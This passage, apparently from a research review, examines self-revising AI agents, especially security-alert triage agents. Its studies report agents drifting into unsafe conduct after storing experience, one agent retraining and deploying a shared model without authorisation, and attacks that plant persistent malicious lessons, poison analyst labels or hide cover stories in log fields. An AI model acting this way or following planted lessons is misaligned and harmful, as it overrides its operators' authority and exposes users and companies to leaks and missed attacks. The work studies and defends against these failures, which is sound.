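Chen and colleagues also checked whether REFINE's advantage came only from picking a better candidate at the end. They applied REFINE's gate to the rule sets ACE had produced. For phishing, no ACE rule set passed. For host-process alerts, two of the three ACE runs produced a rule set that caught all 40 threats in the evolution set, but these rule sets missed an average of 25.5 of the 60 threats in the later alerts. A rule set can evidently pass a strict gate and still be unsafe if the gate uses the same cases that shaped the rules.

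### What a perfect score proves

Three of REFINE's four test results show no missed threats, but those results rest on very different numbers of threats. Suppose an agent misses each threat independently with probability p. The chance that it catches all n threats is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest miss rate still consistent with a perfect score, at 95% confidence, is the value of p for which that chance equals 5%:

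(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

An agent that misses about 31% of attacks like those in the NTLM-Hash evolution set would still get a perfect score on the set's eight threats one time in 20. For the 50 threats in the phishing evolution set, the miss rate that gives the same one-in-20 chance is about 6%. For larger samples, this rate is approximately 3 divided by the number of threats.

These two upper bounds on REFINE's miss rates are too low, because the gate selected each skill for having no misses on exactly those cases. An agent can pass the gate by fitting those cases. The host-process skill caught all 40 threats in its evolution set, which would put its miss rate below about 7% if the formula applied, but it missed 19% of later threats.

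The test sets give a fairer bound because they weren't used in the selection. The bound is about 4% for phishing (66 threats), 15% for NTLM-Hash (19 threats) and 45% for PROC2_HEYE (five threats). Averaging three runs doesn't narrow these bounds much, because every run used the same threats. The bounds also assume that future attacks will resemble those in the sample, but attackers have a strong incentive to make them different.

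A simulated SOC also shows how little a short clean record guarantees. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) built an artificial company network and put a language model at the end of its alert pipeline. In the first three simulated periods, the model judged 25 attacks and dismissed none, which by the formula is consistent with a miss rate of up to 11%. In three new periods, it dismissed four attacks.

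To show a miss rate below 1% at the same confidence, a SOC would need to see the agent catch 299 threats in a row. The two NTLM-Hash sets together contained 27 threats. The SOC could stage attacks to get more cases, but its testers would choose them and might overlook the same gaps as the agent.

### Removing parts of the method

Chen and colleagues removed parts of REFINE one at a time and reran the host-process evolution set to learn which parts matter. Without the first skill, average recall fell from 1.0 to 0.933, or about three missed threats out of 40. Removing the sampling that puts missed threats first had the same effect on recall. None of the three runs in either case produced a skill that met the requirement, so a SOC with the gate in place would have gone back to human triage.

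When the researchers removed both repeated reflection and the gate on each batch, recall was 0.975 and one run in three produced an acceptable skill. Because they removed the two together, it is unclear how much each contributes. With every part removed, recall was 0.808, about the same as the model's 0.813 with no skill.

Every partial version was more accurate than the full one, which scored 0.763, and the highest reached 0.807. A team that judged the parts by accuracy alone would therefore have removed each one as harmful. But these comparisons all used the evolution set, so they show how REFINE reaches a perfect score there, not whether each part makes the agent safer on later alerts.

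The researchers repeated the main experiment with a second model, Kimi-K2.6. REFINE again reached recall of 1.0 on all four evolution sets, whereas the unrevised model missed threats on three of them. The researchers did not report results on later alerts for this model.

### The size of the rule sets

ACE finished with 18,000 to 58,000 tokens of rules, depending on the alert type, and REFINE finished with 4,100 to 7,600. At roughly three English words for every four tokens and a reading speed of 240 words a minute, a reviewer would need about three hours to read ACE's longest rule set and about 13 minutes to read REFINE's shortest skill. Reading time matters because rules in a long text can interact, so an exception that looks harmless on its own may cancel a warning 20,000 words earlier.

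ACE does have one advantage for reviewers, which is that it stores lessons as separate entries, so someone who already knows the old text can read only the new ones. Zhang and colleagues also argue that language models benefit from long, detailed rules and that caching keeps the cost down. In one of their tests, 91.8% of the input came from the cache. The triage results cast some doubt on the benefit of long rules, since ACE's long rule sets had high accuracy on the evolution sets but most of them later lost much of it. However, Chen and colleagues did not vary length on its own, so they can't say that length caused the decline.

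### When the agent revises again

In REFINE, a new round of revision starts when staff find a missed threat in the sample of closed alerts they check, or when accuracy in deployment falls significantly, for example to more than two standard deviations below its recent average.

The first trigger can take a while to fire. Suppose one in every 1,000 closed alerts is an attack, and staff check 100 closed alerts a day. They have about a 10% chance of finding an attack on any given day, so the faulty skill would stay in service for about ten days on average. The second trigger may never fire. Chen and colleagues allow a SOC to monitor the share of alerts the agent closes instead of the agent's accuracy, and the backup rule would raise that share. Accuracy is hard to measure when most closed alerts get no verdict.

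After either trigger, REFINE draws a new evolution set from the latest period and writes a new skill from scratch. It doesn't carry over old cases, because some no longer match the company's needs. As a result, the gate can test only for recent attacks. If a kind of credential theft last appeared a year ago, a new skill could pass the gate without being able to recognise it. Most of the text may also have changed, so a reviewer can't compare the new skill with the old one line by line, as NIST's baselines would allow for a small edit.

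The trial covers one round of revision and one later test. It can't show whether a skill becomes safer or more dangerous after ten rounds, when each version has influenced which alerts the analysts see.

### Who writes the labels

REFINE learns from analysts' verdicts, and its recall is measured only on the threats they escalated. If an analyst wrongly dismisses an attack, its alert enters the evolution set labeled as harmless. The search then rewards skills that close alerts about similar attacks, and the reported recall stays at 1.0.

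*Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026) gives an idea of how often analysts might make such errors. In the study, 12 analysts at a European SOC looked at six real cases and said whether each was a true problem and why. They decided correctly 83% of the time, but only 39% of their explanations matched the actual cause. The study is small, and the paper doesn't generalise from it to other SOCs. Still, one wrong verdict in six would be serious for a method that tries to reproduce every escalation. The poor explanations matter for agents that also learn from analysts' written comments.

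Chen and colleagues treat disagreement between analysts more as a difference in standards than as error. They also assume that nobody tampers with the alerts or the labels, and they exclude attackers who exploit gaps in the skill. An intruder who knew that a SOC used such an agent could break this assumption without access to any of the SOC's systems, by triggering the same harmless alert every night until the analysts' dismissals led the agent to write a rule dismissing it. The intruder could then exploit the gap created by that rule.

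Nobody has publicly tested that attack on REFINE, but Canale tested a simpler one. Without attacker interference, a language model in the simulation removed 90% of false alarms but also dismissed 31% to 44% of the attacks it reviewed. It dismissed more of them when simulated attackers wrote cover stories into log fields they controlled. Each story affected one verdict, but if a revising agent accepted one and turned it into a rule, it would affect every later alert the rule covered.

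### Other agents that revise their rules

Few published studies test rules that other SOC agents wrote themselves, and the closest examples test something narrower. *RuleAutoPilot* (2026) describes GRIDAI, a system whose agents decide whether a web attack is new or a variant of a known one, then write or repair an intrusion-detection rule. Its developers tested it on samples of web attacks, which leaves open how many harmless events the rules would flag. In *Self-Evolving Static Analysis via LLM Pseudo-Labeling* (2026), an agent rewrites its own queries for finding flaws in program code, using verdicts from a second language model instead of human labels. Both systems write rules that detect problems, whereas a triage agent's rules can also close alerts, so a bad rule can hide something a detector has already found.

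*AgentSOC* (Roy and Singh, 2026) proposes a closed loop in which an agent assembles playbooks and learns from their outcomes. The demonstration used 5,000 login events, an invented network of 50 machines and a worked example of one incident. It showed that the parts can run together in about half a second, but did not measure missed threats over time.

Canale's simulation contains the closest parallel to the ACE and GEPA results, although it changed a model's weights rather than its written rules. Canale trained a small triage model on labelled alerts and then trained it further with rewards for correct verdicts. Before the reward training, the model wrongly closed 36% of the alerts for types of attack it had not seen in training. Afterwards, it closed between 43% and 86% of them across six runs.

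Vendors give more detail about their deployed products' procedures than about their safety. Microsoft's triage agent turns an analyst's comment into a "lesson", but only for alerts about emails. The analyst previews the lesson and chooses whether to teach it to the agent, and the software checks that the lesson is relevant and doesn't conflict with earlier feedback. Microsoft's documentation doesn't mention testing the lesson on past alerts or give a rate of missed threats. An analyst could therefore approve a lesson that reads well without finding out which attacks it would cause the agent to miss.

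Elastic, a security software company, has published figures from its own security operations center (SOC). Its agents read how analysts closed alerts from the same detection rule over the previous 30 days, including notes on where the AI went wrong. After Elastic added this history, along with investigation guides and staff records, agreement between the agents and the analysts rose from 60% to 92%. Elastic does not divide the remaining 8% into false alarms and missed attacks. Analysts also see the agent's verdict before recording their own and can accept it with one click, which may itself raise agreement. Elastic's staff, not the agents, adjust the prompts. People can also edit the system prompt of the SOC assistant in *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) and rerun an investigation; the assistant does not make these changes itself.

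A SOC might also get better triage without letting the agent change its rules. Tsegai and colleagues tested five ways of organising a fixed agent's reasoning on 1,247 replayed alerts, and each missed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts. Asking an agent to review its own decision increased errors. One method that did this corrected 16 wrong decisions but turned 79 correct ones into wrong ones. Their own design uses separate agents for the challenge and the final judgement, and requires stronger evidence before closing an alert. It missed seven of the 225 attack alerts (3.1%).

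However, that benchmark is easier than it sounds. Two detection rules for web-server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. The single instruction "escalate web-server errors" would therefore have caught two more attacks than the best agent, with no false alarms. A self-revising agent could learn that instruction from a few verdicts and score very well, but in a network where harmless faults cause the same errors, following it would fill the analysts' queue with false alarms.

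## Laboratory experiments on self-revision that goes wrong

REFINE's developers measured how many attacks an agent missed after it rewrote its rules. Laboratory researchers have asked more broadly whether an agent that learns from its own work still refuses dangerous requests and serves the people it works for. They use simulated customers, files and websites so they can control exactly what the agent has stored and compare its behaviour with and without that material.

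### Misevolution

Shao and colleagues published the first systematic study of the problem in September 2025. They use the term "misevolution" for self-revision that deviates in unintended ways and leads to undesirable or harmful results, even if nobody attacks the agent. They looked for it in an agent's memory, tools, workflow and weights.

In one memory experiment, a coding agent worked on a standard set of real software bugs for three rounds and distilled its attempts into strategies for later use. The researchers then gave it 160 requests for malicious code, with those bug-fixing strategies in its prompt and the model's weights unchanged. It refused 54.4% of the requests, down from 99.4% before the exercise. It produced harmful code for 20.6%, up from 0.6%, and neither refused nor succeeded on the remaining 25%.

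Another experiment tested whether agents repeat actions that worked before but no longer fit. The researchers wrote 40 cases in customer service, sales, medicine and finance, each with a history of earlier actions and the feedback they received, followed by a new request. In one medical case, the agent reassured a user with a gunshot wound and suggested deep breathing. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all repeated actions that had worked before, against the interests of the user or the company, in more than 60% of cases. Without the histories, none of the seven models did so even once.

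The researchers wrote these histories by hand, so the result shows what an agent does with a misleading record but not how often it would build one. In a smaller test, an agent built its own record over 100 rounds of simulated customer service. It behaved safely until round 60, so a safety check at round 50 would have found nothing wrong. At round 60, its unsafe answers jumped. According to the logs, it had recently granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating.

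For tools, the agent first did a harmless task, such as unpacking a file archive, and could save the program it wrote. It then got a similar task that called for more care, such as unpacking an archive that someone might have tampered with. Across eight models and 25 pairs of tasks, the agent handled the second task unsafely 65.5% of the time on average. The worst model, GPT-4o, did so over 76% of the time, which is the figure given in the paper's introduction. In nearly half of the failures, the saved tool was sound, but the agent used it without the checks the new task needed. A reviewer who tested each tool when the agent saved it would have missed those cases.

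In the workflow experiment, an automatic search ran for 20 rounds, redesigning the steps of a coding agent based only on how well it solved programming problems. The winning design ran the model three times and chose among the results. The choosing step favoured more detailed answers, which were more harmful when the request was malicious. Models that trained on tasks they had invented also became less safe, although the tasks contained nothing explicitly harmful. Their safety declined gradually, unlike the sudden change in the customer-service agent.

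The researchers tried a simple remedy for most of these problems, usually a sentence or two in the prompt. For example, they told the agents with stored memories that the memories were for reference only and that each decision must fit the current context.

| What changed | Measure | Before | After self-revision | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored strategies | Refused requests for malicious code | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
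| Stored past cases | Acted against the user's or company's interest, average | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |
| Tools the agent wrote | Handled the second task unsafely, average | – | 65.5% | Not tested |
| Tools from the internet | Refused projects with hidden malicious code, best model | – | 7.28% | 69.0% |
| Workflow | Produced harmful code | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |
| Weights | Safe answers, one 7-billion-parameter model | Above 62.75% | 59.5% | 62.75% |

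The remedy for weights was a round of safety training rather than a prompt. Every remedy helped, but those for memory, workflow and weights did not restore the original level of safety.

### Results on newer models

The models in that study are now old. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) repeats the 40 memory cases and the tool tests on 11 newer models. It is not a fully independent replication, because it updates an earlier report by Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Lab, where Shao also worked. Ten of the 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, gave unsafe answers in 62.5% to 80% of the memory cases, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave none.

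These averages combine domains with very different results. In customer service, the ten models gave almost no unsafe answers without a history, but gave them in 90% to 100% of cases with one. In sales, they gave unsafe answers in 40% to 80% of cases even without a history, so memory explains only part of the failure there. A prompt reminder cut GPT-5.2's rate of unsafe answers in sales from 100% to zero but left it at 100% in customer service. Each domain had only ten cases, so one answer changes a model's rate by ten percentage points.

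When reusing their own tools, the newer models produced unsafe outcomes in 24% to 56% of cases, compared with 56% to 76% for the older ones. The newer models still adopted software with hidden malicious code 82% to 95% of the time. A safety reminder reduced this rate from 95.0% to 2.7% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 86.2% to 3.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but Seed-OSS-36B stayed at 89%. Some models can evidently recognise such code but don't look for it unless prompted.

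Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored perfectly on the memory cases but not on other tests. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave seven models stored experience from only harmless tasks, then sent them harmful requests. All seven became less safe on all three sets of tests. The share of harmful requests that Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out rose from 17% to 23% for browser tasks and from 30.1% to 39.0% for household tasks.

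Long prompts alone can degrade a model's behaviour, so Zhao and colleagues ran a control that replaced the stored experience with extra system instructions of the same length. Across five models, harmful browser requests succeeded on average 41.2% of the time at the start, 53.4% with the experience and 42.6% with the extra instructions. Nearly all of the increase therefore came from the content of the experience rather than its length.

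*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* also describes an experiment that found no loss of safety. Agents spent 48 hours on Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, and could edit the file that holds their core instructions. The researchers gave one agent's edited file to four models and showed them 30 web pages containing hidden hostile instructions. All four models followed the hidden instructions on fewer pages than before. For the weakest model the number dropped from 16 to 10, but for two others it dropped by only one. About a third of the forum's 100 most popular posts discussed safety awareness, which probably explains the result. Agents that started with strict security instructions mostly left their files alone.

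### How a lesson loses its conditions

Suppose a customer receives a broken kettle, asks for a refund, gets it and gives the agent five stars. The agent stores the action and the rating. The next customer complains that a parcel is two days late. The agent finds the earlier case because both are complaints, and it offers a refund the customer didn't ask for. This customer also gives five stars, so the agent now has two cases in favour of refunds. The first refund was right because the kettle was broken, but the stored case doesn't include that condition.

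The backup rule has the same fault. The agent kept the dismissal and the subnet, and dropped the server, the job and the hour.

Distilling an agent's experience into a lesson can make the agent less safe. In *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave an agent its experience of successful, harmless tasks either as the full record or as a skill distilled from it, then sent it harmful requests. On household tasks, the agent took at least one unsafe action in 70.7% of runs with the records and 86.7% with the skills. On two sets of computer tasks, the rate was about six percentage points higher with the skills. Distilling changed the text's length, wording and structure as well as its level of detail, so the experiment can't show that lost conditions caused the increase.

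The step-by-step procedures in the skills seem to contribute most to unsafe behavior. When the researchers deleted them and kept the descriptions, the unsafe rate fell by 7.7 to 19.4 points. A procedure explains how to finish a task but seldom covers when to stop. Zhao and colleagues reached a similar view after reading cases in which stored experience had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. Most of these cases involved task instructions that were harmless in their original setting.

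More revision made the problem worse. Zhang, Shen and colleagues put five models' skills through 100 rounds of revision, keeping edits according to how well they worked on harmless tasks. Performance on those tasks rose by 9.6 points on average, while the unsafe rate on harmful requests rose by 4.9 points. Every final set of skills was less safe than the set it started from. An operator who tracked only performance would have seen steady progress, as with accuracy in the triage trial.

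Skills written by human experts also raised the unsafe rate, by 12.7 points on average, compared with 10.3 points for skills that agents distilled from their own work. The experiments therefore partly measure the effect of giving an agent good instructions, whoever writes them. The tests begin with a harmful request, which a triage agent seldom gets from its own analysts. It is more likely to encounter one in text that an attacker controls, such as an email or a log entry.

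Lost conditions can also make an agent less capable. Lee (2026) warns in *RRSI* that an agent revising its own harness can memorise its training tasks, so that its gains shrink or vanish on other tasks. Lee's method limits how many edits the agent can make at once and screens out edits that suit only one benchmark. Even with these controls, the largest gain was 14.1 points on the tasks used for revision and 4.7 points on unfamiliar ones.

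When Zhao and colleagues had agents store their refusals as well as their successes, the agents carried out fewer harmful requests but also completed fewer ordinary tasks, because they refused some harmless requests. A triage agent that learned caution in the same way might escalate too many harmless alerts, which would be safer than missing attacks but would return work to the analysts.

### An agent that replaced its own model

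All these agents were built to revise themselves. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* (2026) describes an agent that changed itself during an ordinary repair. Irregular, an AI security company, ran a coding agent and a separate application on the same open-weights model, meaning one whose weights the operator holds and can retrain. The application translated plain-language requests into an invented query language called kelp, and it got every test query wrong. The researchers told the agent that users were getting incorrect outputs and asked it to make the system handle the queries correctly.

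The agent could edit the application's code, and it also had the model's weights, training tools and a way to deploy a new model. It identified the shared model as the source of the errors. Without being asked, it trained the model further and installed the new version, which then powered both the application and all future instances of the agent.

The agent's surroundings strongly affected whether it proposed retraining. Agents were more likely to propose it when they had access to the weights and training tools, and less likely when there was a clear way to fix the application. Capable models proposed it even when neither the task nor the code hinted at it, although they were less reliable at completing the whole update.

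Retraining also had effects that a test of kelp queries would not reveal. Irregular showed that retraining could store sensitive details in the weights, and that the new model could repeat them even after it lost access to the source data. In another demonstration, the model stopped refusing something it had previously learned to refuse. Both changes affected every service and agent that ran on the shared model.

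The request covered a repair to one application, but the agent changed a model that other services depended on. Training a model and deploying a fix are both normal engineering work, so a system that checks permissions one step at a time could allow both, even though nobody had separately authorised the combination. Model weights are not part of the operating rules, and approving changes to them raises further questions, but an agent can also overreach with text, as the triage agent did with its backup rule.

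Denying the agent write access to the live model would have prevented the replacement more reliably than a warning in its instructions. The agent could still propose retraining, and the owner could then ask which other services use the model.

### Planted lessons

Hostile text on a web page or in an email can mislead any agent during a task. A fixed agent returns to its original state when the session ends, but a self-revising agent may already have written the text into its memory or a skill. Lin, Deng and colleagues point out that the attack then persists without further effort by the attacker, because the agent loads the text in later sessions as one of its own lessons. They tested 40 attacks on Hermes, an open-source agent framework designed around self-revision. All 40 persisted, and the framework's security scanner caught only one.

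A planted lesson does harm only if the agent writes it into a skill, loads that skill for a later task, and follows it. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Practice Makes Unsafe*, give the example of a user who asks for a useful setup routine that also sends private files to an outside address. The agent saves the routine as a skill. Much later, somebody asks for the standard setup, and the agent follows the skill and leaks the files.

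Mao and colleagues erased everything except the agents' skills between tasks so that they could measure each step. Agents worked through 18 tasks, half of them malicious, and then did three harmless tasks in a new session. The researchers tested 21 combinations of agent and revision method, all running on the language model MiniMax-M2.7. Agents wrote unsafe skills in all 21 combinations, loaded them in the new session in 19, and caused harm in that session in 15. When the researchers replaced the malicious tasks with harmless ones, agents caused harm in an average of 1.5% of new-session tasks, down from 13.1%.

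A reviewer reading the skills might not have noticed the danger. A language model scored how legitimate the unsafe steps would look to a reviewer, and the average for AutoSkill, one widely affected method, was about 4 out of 5. The unsafe steps were usually part of otherwise useful procedures.

Mao and colleagues compared several defences on one agent, OpenClaw. Their own defence, SafeEvolve, uses a language model to look for unsafe passages in each new skill, then repairs them only by deleting or narrowing text. It also records harm once a skill is in use and retires skills that accumulate too much. A variant, SafeEvolve-UP, accepts a repair only if the skill still works on a set of harmless tasks. SecureClaw and ClawKeeper are existing security tools for OpenClaw. The "usefulness only" defence follows the same steps as SafeEvolve but has no information about safety.

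| Defence | Tasks that loaded an unsafe skill | Tasks with harm | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.3% | 21.3% | 53.3% |
| Usefulness only | 30.7% | 8.0% | 72.0% |
| SecureClaw | 24.7% | 4.7% | 60.0% |
| ClawKeeper | 25.3% | 7.3% | 59.3% |
| SafeEvolve | 8.7% | 4.0% | 40.7% |
| SafeEvolve-UP | 11.3% | 5.3% | 52.0% |

SafeEvolve had the least harm, but it beat SecureClaw by only one task in 150, and its agents completed far fewer tasks. Its clearer advantage is that its agents loaded unsafe skills much less often. Under SecureClaw, agents still loaded an unsafe skill in about a quarter of tasks, so they depended on other protections to avoid following it. Pruning skills for usefulness alone removed more than half of the harm, which suggests that some of the unsafe skills were also not useful.

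A guard can instead check each action just before the agent takes it. Zhang, Shen and colleagues added one that stopped the run whenever it classified an action as unsafe. Among agents with skills, the unsafe rate fell from 86.7% to 44.0% on household tasks. On the two sets of computer tasks, it fell from 30.7% to 6.9% and from 66.2% to 20.0%. Accuracy on harmless tasks fell by 5.8 points on average. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that such controls usually do not repair the stored memory or workflow, so the agent may request the same action again. A guard would also have trouble with the backup rule, because closing alerts is a normal part of the triage agent's job.

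### From laboratory rates to deployment

None of these percentages is an estimate of how often deployed agents go wrong. For a planted lesson, that frequency depends on the three steps:

P(harm) = P(written) × P(loaded, if written) × P(followed, if loaded)

Here P(harm) is the chance that a later task does harm through an unsafe skill. The experiments give some idea of the last two factors, but the researchers largely determined the first by choosing what the agent encountered. Mao and colleagues made half of their learning tasks malicious and built those from attack patterns that had already worked in trials. Irregular gave its agent every tool needed to replace the model. The same request could not have led to the model's replacement in a company that withheld any of those tools.

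Harm can be common even when exposure is rare, however, because a stored lesson can keep affecting later tasks. In two of the combinations that Mao and colleagues examined more closely, harm in the new session rose from 16.0% of tasks with no malicious exposure to 35.3% after three malicious tasks. Six more malicious tasks raised it only to 41.3%. If an agent handled 200 tasks a day and one in 10,000 planted a bad lesson, this would happen about once every 50 days, but each lesson could affect every similar task until somebody removed it.

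The laboratory runs were also short compared with months of deployment. Zhao and colleagues followed their agents for up to 800 steps and saw no recovery, but they leave open what happens after that. In November 2026, Zhang, Shen and colleagues were still testing fairly small models, which may behave differently from the strongest ones. Estimating how often self-revision goes wrong in deployment would require logs from deployed agents that link each rule change to the tasks that later loaded it.

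## Field studies of how agents' rule files grow and go stale

Many software projects publish the edit histories of their agents' rules, which security teams rarely do. A coding agent usually starts each session by reading a file named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which contains operating rules such as which commands to run and which folders to leave alone. Projects keep this file in the same repository as their code, where version control saves each edit as a commit with a date and an author. Researchers can therefore trace a single rule from its addition to its removal.

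### Who edits the files

Zarzycki (2026), in *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, checked 22,854 popular, active repositories and found instruction files in 26.3% of them. Of the 106,279 commits that touched these files, 24.5% carried a coding agent's signature. The true share of commits involving agents is probably higher, because some tools leave no signature.

These edits often get little scrutiny. In *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, Yang, He and Zhou (2026) studied 2,870 pull requests, which are proposed changes that others can review before they take effect. About a third showed signs of AI authorship. Around 72% received no comment evaluating the change to the instruction file. Reviewers often commented only on the code in the same pull request.

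AI reviewers caught few of the problems that human reviewers did. Yang and colleagues gave three coding agents the full repositories and compared their reviews with 1,912 valid concerns from human reviewers. The best agent recovered 3.9% of these concerns and the worst 1.3%. One agent praised an instruction file for avoiding a legacy folder that did not exist. The scoring counted only matches with human comments, so the agents may have found other problems, but they clearly could not replace the human reviewers.

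Shanto, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files*, traced the edits to 448 files and found a median of one author per file. Because one person usually looks after each file, often nobody else knows why a rule exists if that person forgets.

### Why rules accumulate

*Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (Chakrabarti, 2026) tracked 247,694 instructions through the histories of 1,867 repositories. The number of instructions in the average file grew by 226% over the file's life. Maintainers seldom removed instructions one at a time. Two thirds of the removed instructions were deleted in mass rewrites, where a single commit removed at least three quarters of the file. The 52 files that Chakrabarti followed most closely around a rewrite grew faster after it than before.

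Chakrabarti argues that rule files grow because a maintainer can write a new rule in seconds after a failure, but can't safely delete an old one without knowing why it was added. Testing rules one at a time doesn't show whether a rule is still needed, because two rules may prevent the same failure. Removing either one then looks harmless, but removing both brings the failure back. A full test would have to cover every combination of rules, or about 550 billion combinations for the median file of 39 instructions.

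Suppose a new analyst finds the triage agent's backup rule a year after the agent wrote it. The agent didn't record in the rule which job caused the false alarms, so the analyst can't check whether that job still runs. The analyst will probably keep the rule, because deleting it might bring back a nightly false alarm and keeping it does no visible harm.

In Chakrabarti's model, the chance that someone deletes an instruction at age a, counted in commits, is roughly

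h(a) ≈ ρ(a) × s(a)

Here ρ(a) is the chance that the maintainer can recover the original reason, and s(a) is the chance that the instruction is surplus. Chakrabarti assumes that the chance of recovering a reason decays at a constant rate, so ρ(a) = e^(−ba). The chance of deletion therefore shrinks so fast that its sum over an instruction's life stays finite, and some fraction of instructions survives indefinitely. If new instructions keep arriving at a steady rate, the file grows without limit. The best fit to the data was b = 0.222, so the chance of recovering a reason halves about every three commits. At that rate, maintainers would never individually delete 74.5% of the instructions they add.

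The histories fit this account better than the main alternatives. Older rules were less likely to be deleted, the opposite of what we would expect if maintainers mostly deleted rules because they were out of date. Authors also deleted their own instructions 1.33 times as often as other people did, which fits with authors remembering their reasons. Still, nobody recorded what the maintainers knew at the time, and old rules might survive partly because they are useful. Chakrabarti therefore ran an experiment that controlled whether the reasons were available.

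### Recording the reason

Each trial used a writing task with two or three hidden requirements, such as a set number of sentences. One language model wrote responses by following a list of instructions. A second model maintained the list using only vague complaints, such as that the response had the wrong number of sentences. Each round used a fresh copy of the second model, with no information from earlier rounds except what the list contained. In one version of the experiment, the second model could attach a comment to each instruction, recording the failure that prompted it, a possible cause and what happened afterwards. The writing model never saw these comments.

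After 51 rounds, the lists without comments were 211.3% longer than the original instructions, and the lists with comments were 1.4% longer. Both met 44.0% of the hidden requirements, so the comments removed nearly all the extra length without reducing performance. The original instructions met 85.6%.

In a shorter version of the experiment, some maintainers read comments from unrelated tasks. Their lists also became short, but the share of requirements that the responses met was 5.1 percentage points lower than with genuine comments. A rule file can therefore be short because somebody deleted the wrong rules.

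The 51-round result comes from a single run of each trial, with one family of models and very short lists. The requirements never changed, and feedback arrived every round. Chakrabarti also left out rules that rarely apply. A triage rule for an attack that comes once a year would get no feedback most of the time, so even a maintainer with a good record of reasons could misjudge it.

Better models may make the growth worse. When Chakrabarti tested different models as the maintainer and allowed no comments, excess length was 68% with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 572% with the more capable Claude Opus 5.

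Chakrabarti also tested 11 cases from real repositories, using a model to reconstruct the missing reasons from the edit history. The projects' own rewrites had cut the average file from 111 instructions to 27, and agents' compliance in test tasks fell from 42.1% to 37.5%. When a model used the reconstructed reasons to prune the original files, it kept 92 instructions, and compliance was 44.2%. The 17.7% improvement Chakrabarti reports is relative to the rewritten files. The gain over the original files was 2.1 percentage points.

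Most projects could not prune this way without first reconstructing the reasons for their instructions. Chakrabarti found phrases such as "because" in only 0.9% of instructions. Zarzycki, who used a language model to judge each statement, found that 74.0% of directives gave no reason, so about a quarter did. The estimates differ mainly because an instruction can give a reason without using such a phrase. The kind of reason that helped in the experiment is rarer, since only 10.8% of the repositories in Zarzycki's census cited an incident or other evidence anywhere in their instructions.

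### Stale rules

Rules also go out of date, and estimates of how often depend on what researchers count. Treude and Baltes (2026), in *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development*, ran an existing documentation checker on 356 repositories and found references to missing code in 23.0% of them. Ghimire and Damian (2026), in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, checked 41,090 individual references to files and folders and estimated that 2.2% were wrong. The two results are compatible because one wrong reference among dozens of correct ones is enough for a project to count as stale. In Ghimire and Damian's sample, 28% of projects had at least one path that their program could not find, although many of those were false alarms.

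When a correct path went stale, projects fixed it 61% of the time, usually in the same commit that moved the code. The paths they didn't fix had been wrong for a median of 59 days when the study ended. Ghimire and Damian followed the typical file for only about two months, so they have little data on old files.

Ghimire and Damian also checked 184 rules about which parts of a program may use which others, and found that 33 (18%) were already false when they were written. In most of these cases, the code that broke the rule was older than the project's first instruction file. Many of these rules seem to describe the design a team wanted, without mentioning that the code didn't yet follow it. Checking each rule when it is added would catch these errors, but searching for later changes would miss them.

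Agents tend to follow a stale rule even when they have evidence that it is out of date. For *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 small projects in which the instruction file prescribed different conventions from those in the existing code. Two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI, then added a feature to each project. Their choices matched the stale file 90.1% of the time. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but still mostly followed the file. In 20 of 80 runs, Codex CLI rewrote working code to match the file, and the projects' own tests then failed in 17 of those runs.

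Xu and Wu attribute this to the way models rank their inputs. The agent receives the file as an instruction and the code as tool output. Developers train models to give instructions priority over tool output, so that hostile text in a document can't redirect them. When the user's own instructions included one sentence giving existing code precedence over documentation, the share of choices that matched the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%.

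That sentence would be risky in a SOC. Trusting the code was always right in Xu and Wu's projects because the file was always the outdated source. A triage agent's equivalent would be to trust logs over rules, but attackers can write into some log fields, as Canale's simulated attackers did with their cover stories. The sentence also told the agents to report every inconsistency they found, and they reported conflicts in all 160 runs. A SOC could adopt that part more safely by having the agent escalate any alert whose evidence contradicts the rule that would close it.

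### How much an automated audit finds

Hassanzadeh Aliabadi (2026), in *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, recorded 118 agent failures over six weeks in the author's own repository of job applications, language notes and deadlines, which three agent tools edited daily under shared rules. Stale documentation accounted for 48 of the failures, the largest group, but 35 of those came from two audits on a single day. Without that day, stale documentation made up 13 of 83 failures, so the count depends heavily on how hard someone looks for it.

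Hassanzadeh Aliabadi measured what an audit misses by planting 20 more errors in a copy of the repository that had 47 known stale statements. Three models each ran the repository's monthly audit three times.

| Model | Known stale statements found | Planted errors found |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 26.2% | 65.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 49.6% | 80.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 41.1% | 83.3% |

At least 93% of the findings in every run were correct, so the audits wasted little of the author's time, but they were much less reliable as evidence that a document was up to date. Even combined, the three Sonnet runs found only 63.8% of the 47 outdated statements, and all nine runs missed the same 12. These figures are probably too high, because an earlier audit by a language model had already found 22 of the 47.

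The planted errors were easier to find because many of them contradicted another file or a folder listing. The audits caught every wrong schedule but only a third of the outdated deadlines and wrong descriptions of what a script did. A stale triage rule is more like the errors the audits missed, because it can still look sensible after the network has changed. A SOC that tested its audit only with planted errors would probably overestimate how much the audit finds.

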